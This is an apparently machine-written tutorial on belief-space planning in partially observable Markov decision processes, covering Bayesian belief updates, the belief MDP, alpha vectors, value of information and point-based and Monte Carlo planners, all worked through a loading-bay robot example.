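# Belief-space planning: how agents that cannot see the state plan over beliefs, and how ethical rules can be applied to beliefs

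## What does an agent face when it cannot see the state of the world?

Belief-space planning is a way for an agent to choose actions when it cannot observe the true state of the world. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state and plans over those probabilities. An agent with perfect sensors could plan over the states directly. The method applies to robot navigation, factory control, machine maintenance and other tasks in which sensors are noisy or incomplete.

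*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) opens with a robot in a large office building. The robot has a map, but it sometimes overshoots when it moves, and its sensors sometimes register a corridor as a corner. After a while it may be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with some chance of the fifth. A list of possible places with a probability for each can express this. A single best guess with a margin of error cannot, because the average of the fourth and seventh floors is somewhere the robot almost certainly is not.

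The mathematics came from control theory. Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965) set out the general framework, and operations researchers developed it. Among them were Smallwood and Sondik, whose 1973 paper *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* works through the example of maintaining a machine whose internal condition the controller cannot see. The framework reached artificial intelligence in the 1990s, largely through Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman's *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (1994).

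### When the agent can see the state

Suppose a delivery robot has to get past a loading bay where a person may be standing. It can drive through the bay, which is quick but dangerous to anyone inside, or take a slower detour that stays well away from it. It can also stop and look.

Suppose for now that the robot's sensors are perfect. The standard model of its problem is then a Markov decision process, or MDP, which has these parts:

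- **S**, the set of states. A state s is a full description of the world at one moment, as far as the task needs it. Here there are two: the bay is occupied, or it is empty.
- **A**, the set of actions: enter, detour, look.
- **T(s′ | s, a)**, the transition function: the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.
- **R(s, a)**, the reward for taking action a in state s. A look costs 1, so R(s, look) = −1 in both states.
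- **γ**, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1.

"Markov" means that, given the current state and action, knowing earlier states does not change the probabilities of what comes next. If it did, the description of the state would be incomplete.

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives an action for each state. The agent wants the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that this expected sum equals the expected total reward without discounting if the process has a 1 − γ chance of stopping after each step.

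In an MDP, the agent may be very uncertain about what an action will do, but it always knows the current state. This makes the loading bay problem trivial. The agent enters if the bay is empty, takes the detour if it is occupied, and never needs to look first.

### When it cannot

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, has all of those parts and two more. **Ω** is the set of observations the sensors can report. **O(o | s′, a)** is the observation model, which gives the probability of receiving observation o after the agent takes action a and the world moves to state s′.

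The robot's camera reports either "occupied" or "empty", and it is right with probability 0.85 in either case. So O("empty" | empty, look) = 0.85 and O("empty" | occupied, look) = 0.15. Before any look, the probability that the bay is occupied is 0.2. The accuracy and the penalty for looking match those in the tiger problem, a well-known example in which Kaelbling and colleagues have an agent listen at two closed doors before opening one. To keep the example small, nobody arrives or leaves while the robot looks, and entering or taking the detour ends the task.

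In this model, looking is an action like any other. It carries a penalty, and it mostly changes what the robot knows. Most real actions change both the world and the robot's knowledge. Driving down a corridor, for example, changes the robot's position and reveals whether the corridor is a dead end.

The simplest way to act in a POMDP is to treat the latest observation as if it were the state. In the office building, that means doing the same thing in every place that looks the same. Cassandra and colleagues warn that even the best policy of this kind can do arbitrarily badly, and Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan prove this with a two-state example in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994). Both states produce the same observation. One action gives a reward of R in the first state and −R in the second, and the other action does the reverse.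 Whichever action gives R also moves the system to the other state, while the action that gives −R leaves the system where it is.

With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent that sees the state earns 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10. An agent that always responds to the shared observation with the same action at best earns 1 on the first step and loses 1 on every later step, for a total of 1 − 9 = −8. An agent that chooses at random averages a total of 0. An agent that alternates the two actions loses 1 at most once, on the first step, and earns 1 on every later step, so its total is at least −1 + 9 = 8. Raising R widens all the gaps between these totals without limit.

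The observations in this example carry no information. The agent succeeds only because it remembers its own last action, so a record of the past has to contain actions as well as observations.

*Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that policies without memory, which act only on the latest observation, do fairly well in many partially observed tasks. They are not guaranteed to do well, however, and the paper also cites a proof by Littman that finding the best one is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently as problems grow.

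### The whole history

At the other extreme, the agent can keep everything. Its history at time t is the sequence of actions taken and observations received so far:

hₜ = (a₀, o₁, a₁, o₂, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

A policy can map histories to actions or, as in *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026), to probability distributions over actions. The history, together with the model and the starting probabilities, contains all the agent's evidence, so a policy of this form can take all of it into account.

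An agent's history gets longer with every step, without limit, and *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) calls it infeasible as an internal state for that reason. The number of possible histories grows much faster than their length. A robot that only looks, and gets one of two reports each time, has 2 possible histories after one look, 1,024 after ten and more than a million after twenty, and a policy needs an action for each of them. This growth is known in the field as the "curse of history" (*Deep Belief Markov Models for POMDP Inference*, 2025).

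Most of those histories differ in ways that do not matter. What the robot needs from its past is whatever bears on the present state, and a belief keeps exactly that. A belief b is a probability distribution over states, given the history:

b(s) = Pr(s | h)

The values b(s) lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The problem specifies the initial belief, b₀. If the model is correct and the agent updates its belief correctly, the history adds no information about the current state beyond what the belief already contains. A planner can therefore treat beliefs as the states of a new, fully observed process, the belief MDP.

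Kaelbling and colleagues reject the idea of keeping only the most probable state, because an agent has to take its own degree of uncertainty into account. A robot that is lost, for example, should perhaps stop and read a sign. In the loading bay, "empty" is the most probable state whether the chance of a person is 0.2 or 0.0077, but driving in is much riskier at 0.2.

### Updating a belief

The agent does not have to reread its history to get the current belief. It can compute the new belief b′ from the old belief b, the action a it just took and the observation o it just received. Bayes' rule gives

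Pr(s′ | b, a, o) = Pr(o | s′, a, b) × Pr(s′ | a, b) / Pr(o | a, b)

Two substitutions turn this into something the agent can calculate. The observation depends only on the action and the new state, so the first factor is O(o | s′, a). The second factor is the probability of ending in s′, and since the world could have started in any state, it is a sum over all of them: Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s). The denominator does not depend on s′. It only scales the results so that they add up to 1. That leaves

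b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

where ∝ means "proportional to". *Belief-State Engine* (2026) describes the calculation as a prediction followed by a correction. The prediction is the sum: it moves the old probabilities forward through the transition function, before the agent has used the new observation. The correction multiplies each predicted probability by how well that state explains the observation, and then rescales.

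Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four squares, where both steps change the belief. The third square is the goal, which the agent recognises when it gets there. The other three look identical. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes west, and a move into a wall leaves the agent in place. At the start, the agent is equally likely to be in any of the three non-goal squares, so its belief is (0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333).

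The agent moves east, and the prediction step gives (0.067, 0.300, 0.333, 0.300). It does not see the goal, which rules out the third square, and rescaling the other probabilities to sum to 1 gives (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450). After the agent moves east again and still does not see the goal, the belief is (0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736), which puts most of the probability on the fourth square even though the agent has never seen the goal.

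How certain the agent can become depends on how reliable its moves are in the model. Cassandra and colleagues show that when moves never fail, two moves leave the agent certain that it is in the last square. When moves fail one time in ten, some probability always remains on the other ordinary squares.

### The loading bay in numbers

At the loading bay the prediction step changes nothing, because looking does not make a person come or go. All the work is in the correction. Suppose the robot looks once and the camera reports "empty". The two states get these weights:

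- occupied: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- empty: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68

The weights add up to 0.71, so the new probability of a person is 0.03 / 0.71 = 0.042. The sum, 0.71, is also the probability, before the agent looks, that the camera will report "empty". The other cases are calculated the same way.

| Reports received | Weight of occupied | Weight of empty | Chance of these reports | Probability of a person |
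| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| one "empty" | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.042 |
| one "occupied" | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.586 |
| two "empty" | 0.0045 | 0.578 | 0.5825 | 0.0077 |
| two "occupied" | 0.1445 | 0.018 | 0.1625 | 0.889 |
| one of each, in either order | 0.051 | 0.204 | 0.255 | 0.2 |

After an alarm, the probability that the bay is occupied is only 0.586, although the camera is right 85 percent of the time. This is because empty bays are four times as common as occupied ones, which makes false alarms (weight 0.12) nearly as frequent as true ones (0.17).

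One report of each kind brings the probability of a person back to 0.2. The camera is equally reliable in both states, so opposite reports cancel, and only the difference between the number of "occupied" and "empty" reports matters. The 1,024 possible histories of ten looks therefore lead to only 11 different beliefs. A robot that acts on its latest report alone loses information. In the table, if that report is "empty", the probability of a person may be 0.0077 or 0.2, depending on the report before it.

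Each "empty" report multiplies the odds that a person is present by 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18, so the probability keeps falling but never reaches zero.

These numbers depend on the observation model's assumption that the camera's errors on separate looks are independent given the state. If the camera misses a person because a crate blocks its view, a second look from the same spot will probably also miss them. In the extreme case where the second report always repeats the first, it adds no information, and the correct probability after two "empty" reports is still 0.042.

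### Two kinds of probability

A belief is a distribution over states, and a policy produces a distribution over those beliefs. The two phrases sound alike, and confusing them causes errors.

At the start, the robot's belief is 0.2 for occupied and 0.8 for empty. Suppose its policy is "look once, enter if the report is 'empty', otherwise take the detour". Before it looks, it cannot know which belief it will hold afterwards, but the chances are known. There is a 0.71 chance that its probability of a person in the bay will fall to 0.042, and a 0.29 chance that it will rise to 0.586. Cassandra and colleagues note that, in general, a belief and an action can lead to at most as many new beliefs as there are possible observations. If the policy begins with two looks instead, the probability after both looks will be 0.0077, 0.2 or 0.889, with chances of 0.5825, 0.255 and 0.1625 respectively. Under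 both policies, the average probability of a person, weighted by these chances, is still 0.2, so the robot cannot expect looking to make the bay seem safer on average.

The risk of the one-look policy differs between the two layers. When the robot drives in, the probability that it is driving at a person is 0.042. At the start, the probability that the robot will enter an occupied bay is 0.71 × 0.042, or 0.03, because it drives in only 71 percent of the time and otherwise takes the detour. The corresponding quantity over many steps is the policy's occupancy measure, which is how often, in discounted expectation, the policy takes each action at each belief.

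## How does treating the belief as the state make the problem fully observed?

The robot at the loading bay cannot see whether anyone is inside, but it can always compute its belief. In a process whose states are beliefs, it therefore always knows the current state. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that the belief is fully observable as long as the agent knows the model's parameters.

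The robot still does not know which belief it will hold after the next report, but an MDP already allows for uncertainty about the next state.

### Building the belief MDP

The belief MDP keeps the actions and the discount factor of the POMDP. Its states, transition probabilities and rewards are new.

The states of the fully observed problem are all the probability distributions over S, which together form belief space. At the loading bay, the probability p that a person is present specifies the whole belief, so belief space is the line segment from 0 to 1. The robot is certain at the two ends. With three world states belief space is a triangle, with four it is a tetrahedron, and with n it has n − 1 dimensions.

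For the transitions, recall that the old belief, the action and the observation together fix the new belief through Bayes' rule. Only the observation is left to chance, and its probability is

Pr(o | b, a) = Σₛ′ O(o | s′, a) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The probability of moving from b to b′ is the sum of Pr(o | b, a) over all the observations o that lead from b to b′. At the loading bay, each report leads to a different belief. But suppose the camera could also report "blurred" or "no image", and each of these reports was as likely with someone there as with no one there. Both reports would leave the belief at 0.2, so the probability of staying at 0.2 would be the sum of their probabilities.

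*BetaZero* (Moss, Corso and colleagues, 2023) writes the same transition as a sampling procedure. The procedure draws a state from the belief, draws the next state from the transition function, draws an observation, and updates the belief. Sampling is convenient when there are too many states to sum over.

The reward for taking action a at belief b is the average of the ordinary rewards, weighted by the belief:

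r(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a)

Suppose the reward for entering the bay is 10 if it is empty and −100 if it is occupied, and the reward for taking the detour is 0. A look still has a reward of −1. These rewards match those of the tiger problem, where opening the right door gives 10 and opening the wrong one gives −100. The expected reward for entering is then 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p.

This definition gives the agent's true average reward because a correctly computed belief matches the true probabilities. Kaelbling and colleagues give this answer to the objection that the agent appears to earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. When the robot's belief is 0.042, a person is in the bay 4.2 percent of the time, so entering does earn 10 − 110p on average. If the robot wrongly assumed that its camera was 99 percent accurate, a single "empty" report would lower its probability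 of a person to 0.0025. It would then expect 9.72 from entering, when the true average was still 5.35.

Replacing R with r does not change what the agent is maximising. Krishnamurthy (2015), in *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, shows this by averaging in two stages, first over the states possible given a history, which gives r(b, a), and then over histories. He also points out that the agent does not observe the reward it has just received, because that depends on the hidden state. If the agent did see its rewards, they would give it extra evidence about the state, and the model would have to include them among its observations.

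### Why the belief is enough

A plan over beliefs ignores everything in the history that the belief leaves out. To show that this loses nothing, we can compare two agents with different histories and the same belief b. At the loading bay, one robot might not have looked yet while the other has received one "empty" and one "occupied" report, leaving both with a belief of 0.2. Suppose both follow the same plan from now on, in which later actions may depend on later reports.

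1. Both take the same action a. The expected reward is Σₛ b(s) R(s, a), which depends on the belief and not on the history behind it.
2. The probability that the world moves to s′ and the agent then observes o is O(o | s′, a) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s). By the Markov property, T and O depend only on states and the action, so this probability is also the same for both.
3. If both receive the same observation, they compute their new beliefs from the same b, a and o. They therefore hold equal beliefs again.
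4. The first three steps now apply to the next action, and the one after that. Over any fixed number of steps, the two agents have the same expected total reward.
5. If the process never ends, let M be the largest size a reward can have. Everything after the first n steps adds at most γⁿM / (1 − γ), which shrinks to zero as n grows. The infinite totals are therefore equal too.

Each agent can follow any plan the other can, and the plan is worth the same to both. The best plan for one is therefore best for the other, so an optimal policy needs only the belief. A summary of the past with this property is called a sufficient statistic.

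Steps 2 and 3 prove that the two histories give identical distributions over future states, observations and costs, not just equal averages. *Finite Memory Belief Approximation for Optimal Control* (2026) makes this point and concludes that the move to beliefs involves no approximation. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) states that, as a result, the optimal value at a belief equals the optimal value at every history that produces it, and an optimal policy for the belief MDP gives an optimal policy for the POMDP.

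Sometimes a summary even smaller than the belief is enough. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) shows that a summary is sufficient if it can be used to predict both the expected reward of each action and the summary's own next value. The belief meets both conditions. At the loading bay, the difference between the counts of "empty" and "occupied" reports also meets them, and it is a single whole number.

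Other summaries lose information the agent needs. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* gives an example with two cells that may each hold an object. Under one belief, exactly one cell is occupied, and either is equally likely. Under the other, both cells are occupied or both are empty, with equal probability. Each cell has a one-half probability of being occupied under both beliefs, so a list of per-cell probabilities cannot distinguish them. But an action that gives a reward only when both cells are occupied has zero expected reward under the first belief and a positive expected reward under the second.

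### What the proof requires

The agent needs a correct model, since both the update and the predictions in step 2 use T and O. If some part of the model is unknown, the designer can treat it as part of the hidden state. Suppose the camera's accuracy is either 0.85 or 0.6 and the robot does not know which. A state is then a pair, such as "occupied, 0.85", and the robot holds a belief over four pairs. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describes this construction, known as a Bayes-adaptive MDP, as an instance of the same theorem. This construction still needs a starting probability for each possible model.

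The update must also be exact. Step 3 fails if the agent rounds its belief or keeps only a sample of states, because two histories that produce the same approximate belief can give the states different true probabilities.

The reward, too, must depend only on the state and the action. Suppose the robot earned an extra 5 for entering after at least one look. A robot that has not looked and a robot with one report of each kind would both have a belief of 0.2, but only the second would earn the bonus for entering. Adding "has looked" to the description of the state fixes this. The same fix works for any rule about the past that needs only a limited record.

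Delays cause a similar problem. Hauskrecht (2011), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, notes that a belief over the current state is insufficient when observations arrive late or actions take effect late. If a report describes the bay as it was a minute ago, the robot also needs a belief about the state at that time.

Finally, if there is a deadline, the agent must know how many steps remain. A robot with a belief of 0.2 and two looks left is better off than one with the same belief and no looks left.

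The main drawback of the construction is the size of the new state space. The loading bay has two states, but p can take infinitely many values between 0 and 1. Twenty bays, each of which may or may not hold a person, have more than a million joint states, and the belief space has one fewer dimension than the number of joint states. A planner for an ordinary finite MDP can store one value per state in a table, but Krishnamurthy points out that the corresponding calculation for beliefs would have to cover an uncountable set.

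### Planning at the loading bay

In any MDP, the value of a state is what the agent can expect to earn from there if it acts as well as possible. For the belief MDP, this value satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(b) = maxₐ [ r(b, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) V(bₐₒ) ]

Here bₐₒ is the belief after action a and observation o. For each action, the equation adds the immediate reward to the discounted average value of the beliefs that may follow, then takes the highest total. At least one action always reaches that maximum, so the agent does not need to randomise.

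Suppose the robot has time for at most two looks, and let γ = 1, since the task is short. The calculation runs backwards from the last decision.

With no looks left, the robot enters if 10 − 110p is greater than 0, or when p is below 1/11 (about 0.091). At p = 0.2, entering is worth −12, so the robot takes the detour and earns 0.

With one look left, it can act now or look first. From 0.2, an "empty" report lowers p to 0.042, where entering is worth 5.35. An "occupied" report raises p to 0.586, where the detour is better. Looking first is therefore worth −1 + 0.71 × 5.35 + 0.29 × 0 = 2.80. The same calculation at the two beliefs that can follow the first look gives:

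| Probability of a person, with one look left | Best action without looking | Value | Value of looking first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.042, after "empty" | enter | 5.35 | 6.51 |
| 0.2 | detour | 0 | 2.80 |
| 0.586, after "occupied" | detour | 0 | −1 |

With two looks available, a robot with belief 0.2 should look, look again if the report is "empty", and take the detour if it is "occupied". This plan has an expected value of −1 + 0.71 × 6.51 + 0.29 × 0 = 3.62.

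After "empty", the second look is worthwhile because it can change what the robot does. The robot would otherwise enter, but there is an 18 percent chance that the camera now reports "occupied". That report returns p to 0.2 and makes the robot take the detour instead of entering at an expected loss of 12. Avoiding that loss is worth 0.18 × 12, or about 2.16, which is more than the penalty of 1 for looking.

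After "occupied", the last look cannot change the robot's decision. Another "occupied" would raise p to 0.889, and an "empty" would only bring it back to 0.2, which is still above 1/11. The robot would take the detour in either case, so looking would incur a penalty of 1 with no benefit.

Evaluated from the start, the second look lowers the chance of driving at a person from 0.03 to 0.0045. With a penalty of 100 per collision, this raises the expected reward by 2.55. The robot also gives up some safe deliveries, as the chance of entering an empty bay falls from 0.68 to 0.578, which lowers the expected reward by 1.02. The look itself lowers it by another 0.71, since the robot looks again only after an "empty" report. The net gain is 0.82, which raises the expected reward from 2.80 to 3.62.

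These results depend on the penalty of 100. With a penalty of L, the robot would enter whenever p was below 10/(10 + L), which is above zero for any finite L. Raising the penalty to 1,000 lowers this limit from 0.091 to 0.0099, but the robot would still drive in after two "empty" reports, when its belief is 0.0077.

### Alpha vectors

The calculation above covered only a few beliefs, and considering whole plans helps to cover them all. Kaelbling and colleagues draw a plan for a fixed number of steps as a tree, with an action at the top, a branch for each possible observation, and another action at the end of each branch.

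Take the plan "look once, enter if the report is 'empty', otherwise take the detour". If the bay is in fact empty, this plan earns −1 + 0.85 × 10 = 7.5 on average. If the bay is occupied, it earns −1 + 0.15 × (−100) = −16. The pair (7.5, −16) is the plan's alpha vector, written α, which gives the expected total reward of the plan in each state. The robot does not know the state, so at belief b the plan is worth the weighted average

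Σₛ b(s) α(s)

The average for this plan is 7.5(1 − p) − 16p = 7.5 − 23.5p, which is 2.80 at p = 0.2, as before. Its graph against p is a straight line. With three states, the graph would be a flat plane over the triangle of beliefs.

Every plan has such a line, and the value of a belief is the height of the highest line at that point. The value function is therefore piecewise linear, with finitely many segments because there are finitely many plans of a given length. It is also convex, meaning its slope never decreases from left to right, because each new highest line must rise faster or fall more slowly than the one before it. Smallwood and Sondik proved this for every POMDP with finitely many steps to go in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*. A sequel to Åström's 1965 paper, *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete Stateinformation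 II* (1968), had already studied convexity.

With up to two looks, the robot has 38 possible plans. Only five are best anywhere:

| Plan | Value if empty | Value if occupied | Best when p is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enter | 10 | −100 | below 0.019 |
| Look; enter if "empty"; otherwise look again and enter only if that report is "empty" | 8.625 | −29.6 | 0.019 to 0.076 |
| Look; enter if "empty", otherwise detour | 7.5 | −16 | 0.076 to 0.144 |
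| Look; if "empty", look again; enter only after two "empty" reports | 5.375 | −3.4 | 0.144 to 0.613 |
| Detour | 0 | 0 | above 0.613 |

These five pairs of numbers give the exact value of each of the infinitely many beliefs. They also give the whole policy. The robot finds the range that contains its current p and follows the plan for that range. As p rises, the best plan requires more evidence before the robot enters, until looking is no longer worthwhile.

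Krishnamurthy and Hauskrecht prove the general result by working backwards one step at a time. The difficulty is that Bayes' rule divides by Pr(o | b, a), and a quotient of this kind is not a straight line. But the Bellman equation multiplies the value of the new belief by the same Pr(o | b, a), so the two cancel. For any alpha vector α,

Pr(o | b, a) Σₛ′ bₐₒ(s′) α(s′) = Σₛ′ α(s′) O(o | s′, a) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

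The right-hand side contains each b(s) only once, multiplied by a constant, so it is linear in b. If the value function is a maximum of finitely many lines with n steps to go, it is therefore also one with n + 1. The alpha vector for taking action a and then following the plan with vector αₒ after each observation o is

α(s) = R(s, a) + γ Σₒ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) O(o | s′, a) αₒ(s′)

Krishnamurthy minimises costs where Hauskrecht maximises rewards, so his value function is concave, the same shape upside down.

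When there is no last step, the value function remains convex, but Kaelbling and colleagues note that it may have infinitely many segments. A long enough finite plan still comes as close to its value as desired. Convexity can also help when exact planning is infeasible. *Convex Is Back* (2025) uses it to guide the training of neural networks on belief MDPs.

### Why convexity gives information its value

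A convex function never rises above the straight line between two of its points. That is what makes information useful to the agent.

The beliefs that may follow a look average out to the old one. If V is convex, the average of V at the new beliefs is therefore at least as high as V at the old one:

Σₒ Pr(o | b, look) V(bₒ) ≥ V(b)

So a free look can never lower the expected value, a fact that also underlies Good's theorem on free information. For a robot with a belief of 0.2 and only one look available, the best expected value without looking is 0. After a look, the value is 5.35 with probability 0.71 and 0 with probability 0.29, which averages 3.80. The look therefore raises the expected value by 3.80, and the robot should take it if looking reduces its reward by less than that.

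*Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proves, without using convexity, that extra information cannot make an agent's best available policy worse. The agent can ignore the extra reports, so it can still follow every policy it could have followed without them.

The gain is zero when the same plan is best at all the new beliefs, because the value function is then a single straight line between them. For example, the robot gains nothing when it has a belief of 0.586 and one look left, because its next belief will be 0.2 or 0.889 and the detour is best at both.

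Kaelbling and colleagues describe the value function of a typical problem as a bowl. An agent near the edge is almost sure of the state and can choose an action that suits it. An agent in the middle tends to earn less because it is too unsure of the state to do this. At the loading bay, one side of the bowl is lower, because a robot that is certain the bay is occupied can earn only 0, while one that is certain it is empty earns 10. With perfect sensors, the robot would expect 0.8 × 10 = 8 at the start. With two noisy looks, each of which reduces its reward by 1, it expects 3.62.

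Allowing more looks would raise the value further and change what the robot should do after a first report of "occupied". With three looks available, the robot still has two left when that report moves its belief to 0.586. The next report has a 44 percent chance of being "empty", which would return the belief to 0.2 with one look left, a position worth 2.80. Looking again is therefore worth −1 + 0.44 × 2.80, or about 0.23, which is better than the detour. The value at the start rises to 4.04.

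With no limit on looks, the best policy is to keep looking until one report has come up two more times than the other, and then to enter or take the detour, depending on which report leads. This policy has an expected value of 4.47. Kaelbling and colleagues find the same pattern in the tiger problem, where the agent listens until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. When they lower the accuracy of listening from 0.85 to 0.65, the required lead rises to five. In both problems the agent can follow the policy with a simple counter, without computing its belief.

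### Summaries without hidden states

A predictive state representation summarises the history with predictions about future observations instead of hidden states. For each of a set of tests, which are sequences of actions and observations, it records the probability of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions. For any POMDP with finitely many states, there is a set of tests, no larger than the number of states, whose probabilities determine the probability of every other test.

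At the loading bay, one test is enough, in which the robot looks and its camera reports "empty". The probability of getting that report when it looks is q = 0.85 − 0.7p, which is 0.71 at the start, and the robot can recover p as (0.85 − q)/0.7. Using q has the advantage that the robot can check it against later camera reports, whereas it may never find out whether the bay was occupied. But a model built only from such tests has no "occupied" state to which a designer could attach the penalty of 100, so the designer would have to define the harm in terms of something the robot can observe.

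## How are plans over beliefs computed?

With up to two looks, the robot at the loading bay has 38 possible plans. A third look raises the number to 1,446, a fourth to more than two million and a fifth to more than four trillion, because the robot can combine any plan for one camera report with any plan for the other. The planner can discard plans that are never best. Only five of the 38 are best at any belief, so the calculation for a third look compares just 27 plans, which are the 5 × 5 combinations that begin with a look, plus entering and the detour. In larger problems, however, the number of plans worth keeping can still become too large to handle. Practical planners therefore give up some exactness and differ mainly in what they approximate.

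### How hard the problem is

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that deciding whether some policy for a POMDP reaches a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is fixed and no larger than the number of states. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. "Complete" means that an efficient method for this problem would yield one for every other problem in the class. The class includes all of NP, so few researchers expect such a method to exist, although nobody has ruled it out. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also proved that the problem is solvable in polynomial time when the agent can see the state.

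Planning is harder when there is no last step. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, proved that no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP, whether some policy earns more than a given amount, even with discounting. A planner can still get as close as it likes to the best discounted value by planning for enough steps, but if that value is very close to the given amount, the planner may never determine which is larger. Without discounting, even approximate versions of the question are undecidable.

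The difficulty also affects tasks without rewards, such as "visit both warehouses again and again, and never enter the danger zone". Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) note in *REBA* that finding policies for tasks of this general kind is undecidable in POMDPs. The problem is decidable in some special cases where the observations keep revealing the state.

These results concern the hardest problems of each type. They rule out a method that is fast and exact on every problem, but a particular problem may have structure that makes it easy, as the loading bay does.

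### Planning at selected beliefs

An exact planner looks for the best plan at every belief, including beliefs that the agent will never hold. Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2003), in *Point-Based Value Iteration*, avoid this by planning only at a chosen set of beliefs and keeping at most one alpha vector (the list of a plan's values in each state) for each of them. Their algorithm, PBVI, works as follows:

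1. Start with a small set of beliefs, such as the initial belief alone.
2. At each belief in the set, consider every action. For each observation that could follow, compute the next belief and find the existing alpha vector that is highest there.
3. Combine those vectors into a new vector for the action, and keep only the vector of the action that does best at this belief.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a number of times.
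5. Enlarge the set. From each belief, simulate every action once, and add whichever resulting belief lies farthest from those already in the set. Then return to step 2.

In the loading bay example, suppose the set contains the beliefs 0.042, 0.2 and 0.586, and the planner starts with the vectors for entering, (10, −100), and for the detour, (0, 0). The first round produces the plan "look once, enter if the report is 'empty', otherwise detour" at 0.042 and 0.2, and the detour at 0.586. The second round produces the correct two-look plan at 0.2, with its exact value, 3.62. But the first round produces no vector for entering immediately, so it values certainty that the bay is empty at 7.5 instead of 10. This error doesn't matter here because the robot cannot be that certain with one look still left.

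In general, the error depends on how well the set covers the beliefs the agent can reach. Pineau and colleagues show that the error is at most (R_max − R_min) δ / (1 − γ)², where R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards and δ is the greatest distance from any reachable belief to the nearest one in the set. When γ = 0.95, 1 / (1 − γ)² is 400, so the bound is often too loose to be useful.

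Many reachable beliefs lie on paths that no sensible agent would take. SARSOP, which Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee introduced in 2008, is designed to focus on beliefs that an optimal policy would reach. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value at each belief. The lower bound comes from plans it has already found, and the upper bound comes at first from an easier problem, such as one where the agent can see the state. At the loading bay, the lower bound starts at 0, the value of taking the detour, and the upper bound starts at 8, the value with perfect sensors.

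1. From the initial belief, SARSOP simulates a path. At each step it takes the action with the highest upper bound and follows an observation after which the bounds are still far apart.
2. It works back along the path, recomputing both bounds at each belief.
3. It discards any action whose upper bound is below the lower bound of another action, along with beliefs that only such actions reach. Entering at 0.2, for example, is worth −12 and the detour is worth 0, so the planner never has to consider entering there again.
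4. It repeats these steps until the two bounds at the initial belief nearly meet.

The final gap tells the user how far the policy can be from optimal, which PBVI's general bound rarely does in practice.

### Searching from the current belief

PBVI and SARSOP compute a policy before the agent acts. An online planner instead works out only the next action, starting from the belief that the agent holds now, and plans again after each observation. The best-known example is POMCP, from Silver and Veness's *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (2010). It needs only a simulator of the problem and a supply of states sampled from the current belief. It builds a tree of possible histories by running many simulations:

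1. Draw a state from the current belief.
2. At each history h already in the tree, choose the action with the highest score Q(h, a) + c √(log N(h) / N(h, a)). Here Q(h, a) is the average total reward from earlier simulations that took action a at h, and the N's count visits. The second term favours actions that the planner has seldom tried, and c sets how strongly.
3. Simulate the action, which gives a new state, a reward and an observation. Move to the branch for that observation.
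4. On reaching a history that is not yet in the tree, add it, and estimate its value by following a simple default policy for the remaining steps. This is called a rollout.
5. Add the total reward to the averages along the path.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average at the top of the tree. It then keeps the branch that matches the real observation and uses the simulated states stored there as its new belief.

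Each simulation has a definite hidden state, but the resulting plan does not depend on knowing it. The planner averages the results for each history, so simulations with and without a person in the bay count towards the same value of entering. At the start, each simulated entry returns either 10 or −100, and the average slowly approaches −12. The standard deviation of a single result is 44, so the average of 100 entries is typically off by about 4.4, and reducing this error tenfold takes a hundred times as many simulations.

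Silver and Veness applied POMCP to a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶ states, far too many for a planner that sums over them. But sampling does not stop the tree from branching. DESPOT, from Somani, Ye and colleagues (2013), limits this branching by fixing K scenarios in advance. Each scenario is a starting state and the random numbers that determine the outcomes of later actions. The tree includes every action but only the observations that occur in some scenario, so after D steps it has at most |A|ᴰ K branches, compared with |A|ᴰ |Ω|ᴰ for the full tree. DESPOT searches this tree using upper and lower bounds.

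A small sample of scenarios can mislead the planner. With ten scenarios drawn from the robot's initial belief, there is an 11 percent chance that none has a person in the bay, and entering then appears to be worth 10. DESPOT therefore penalises large policy trees, which are more likely to fit chance features of the sample.

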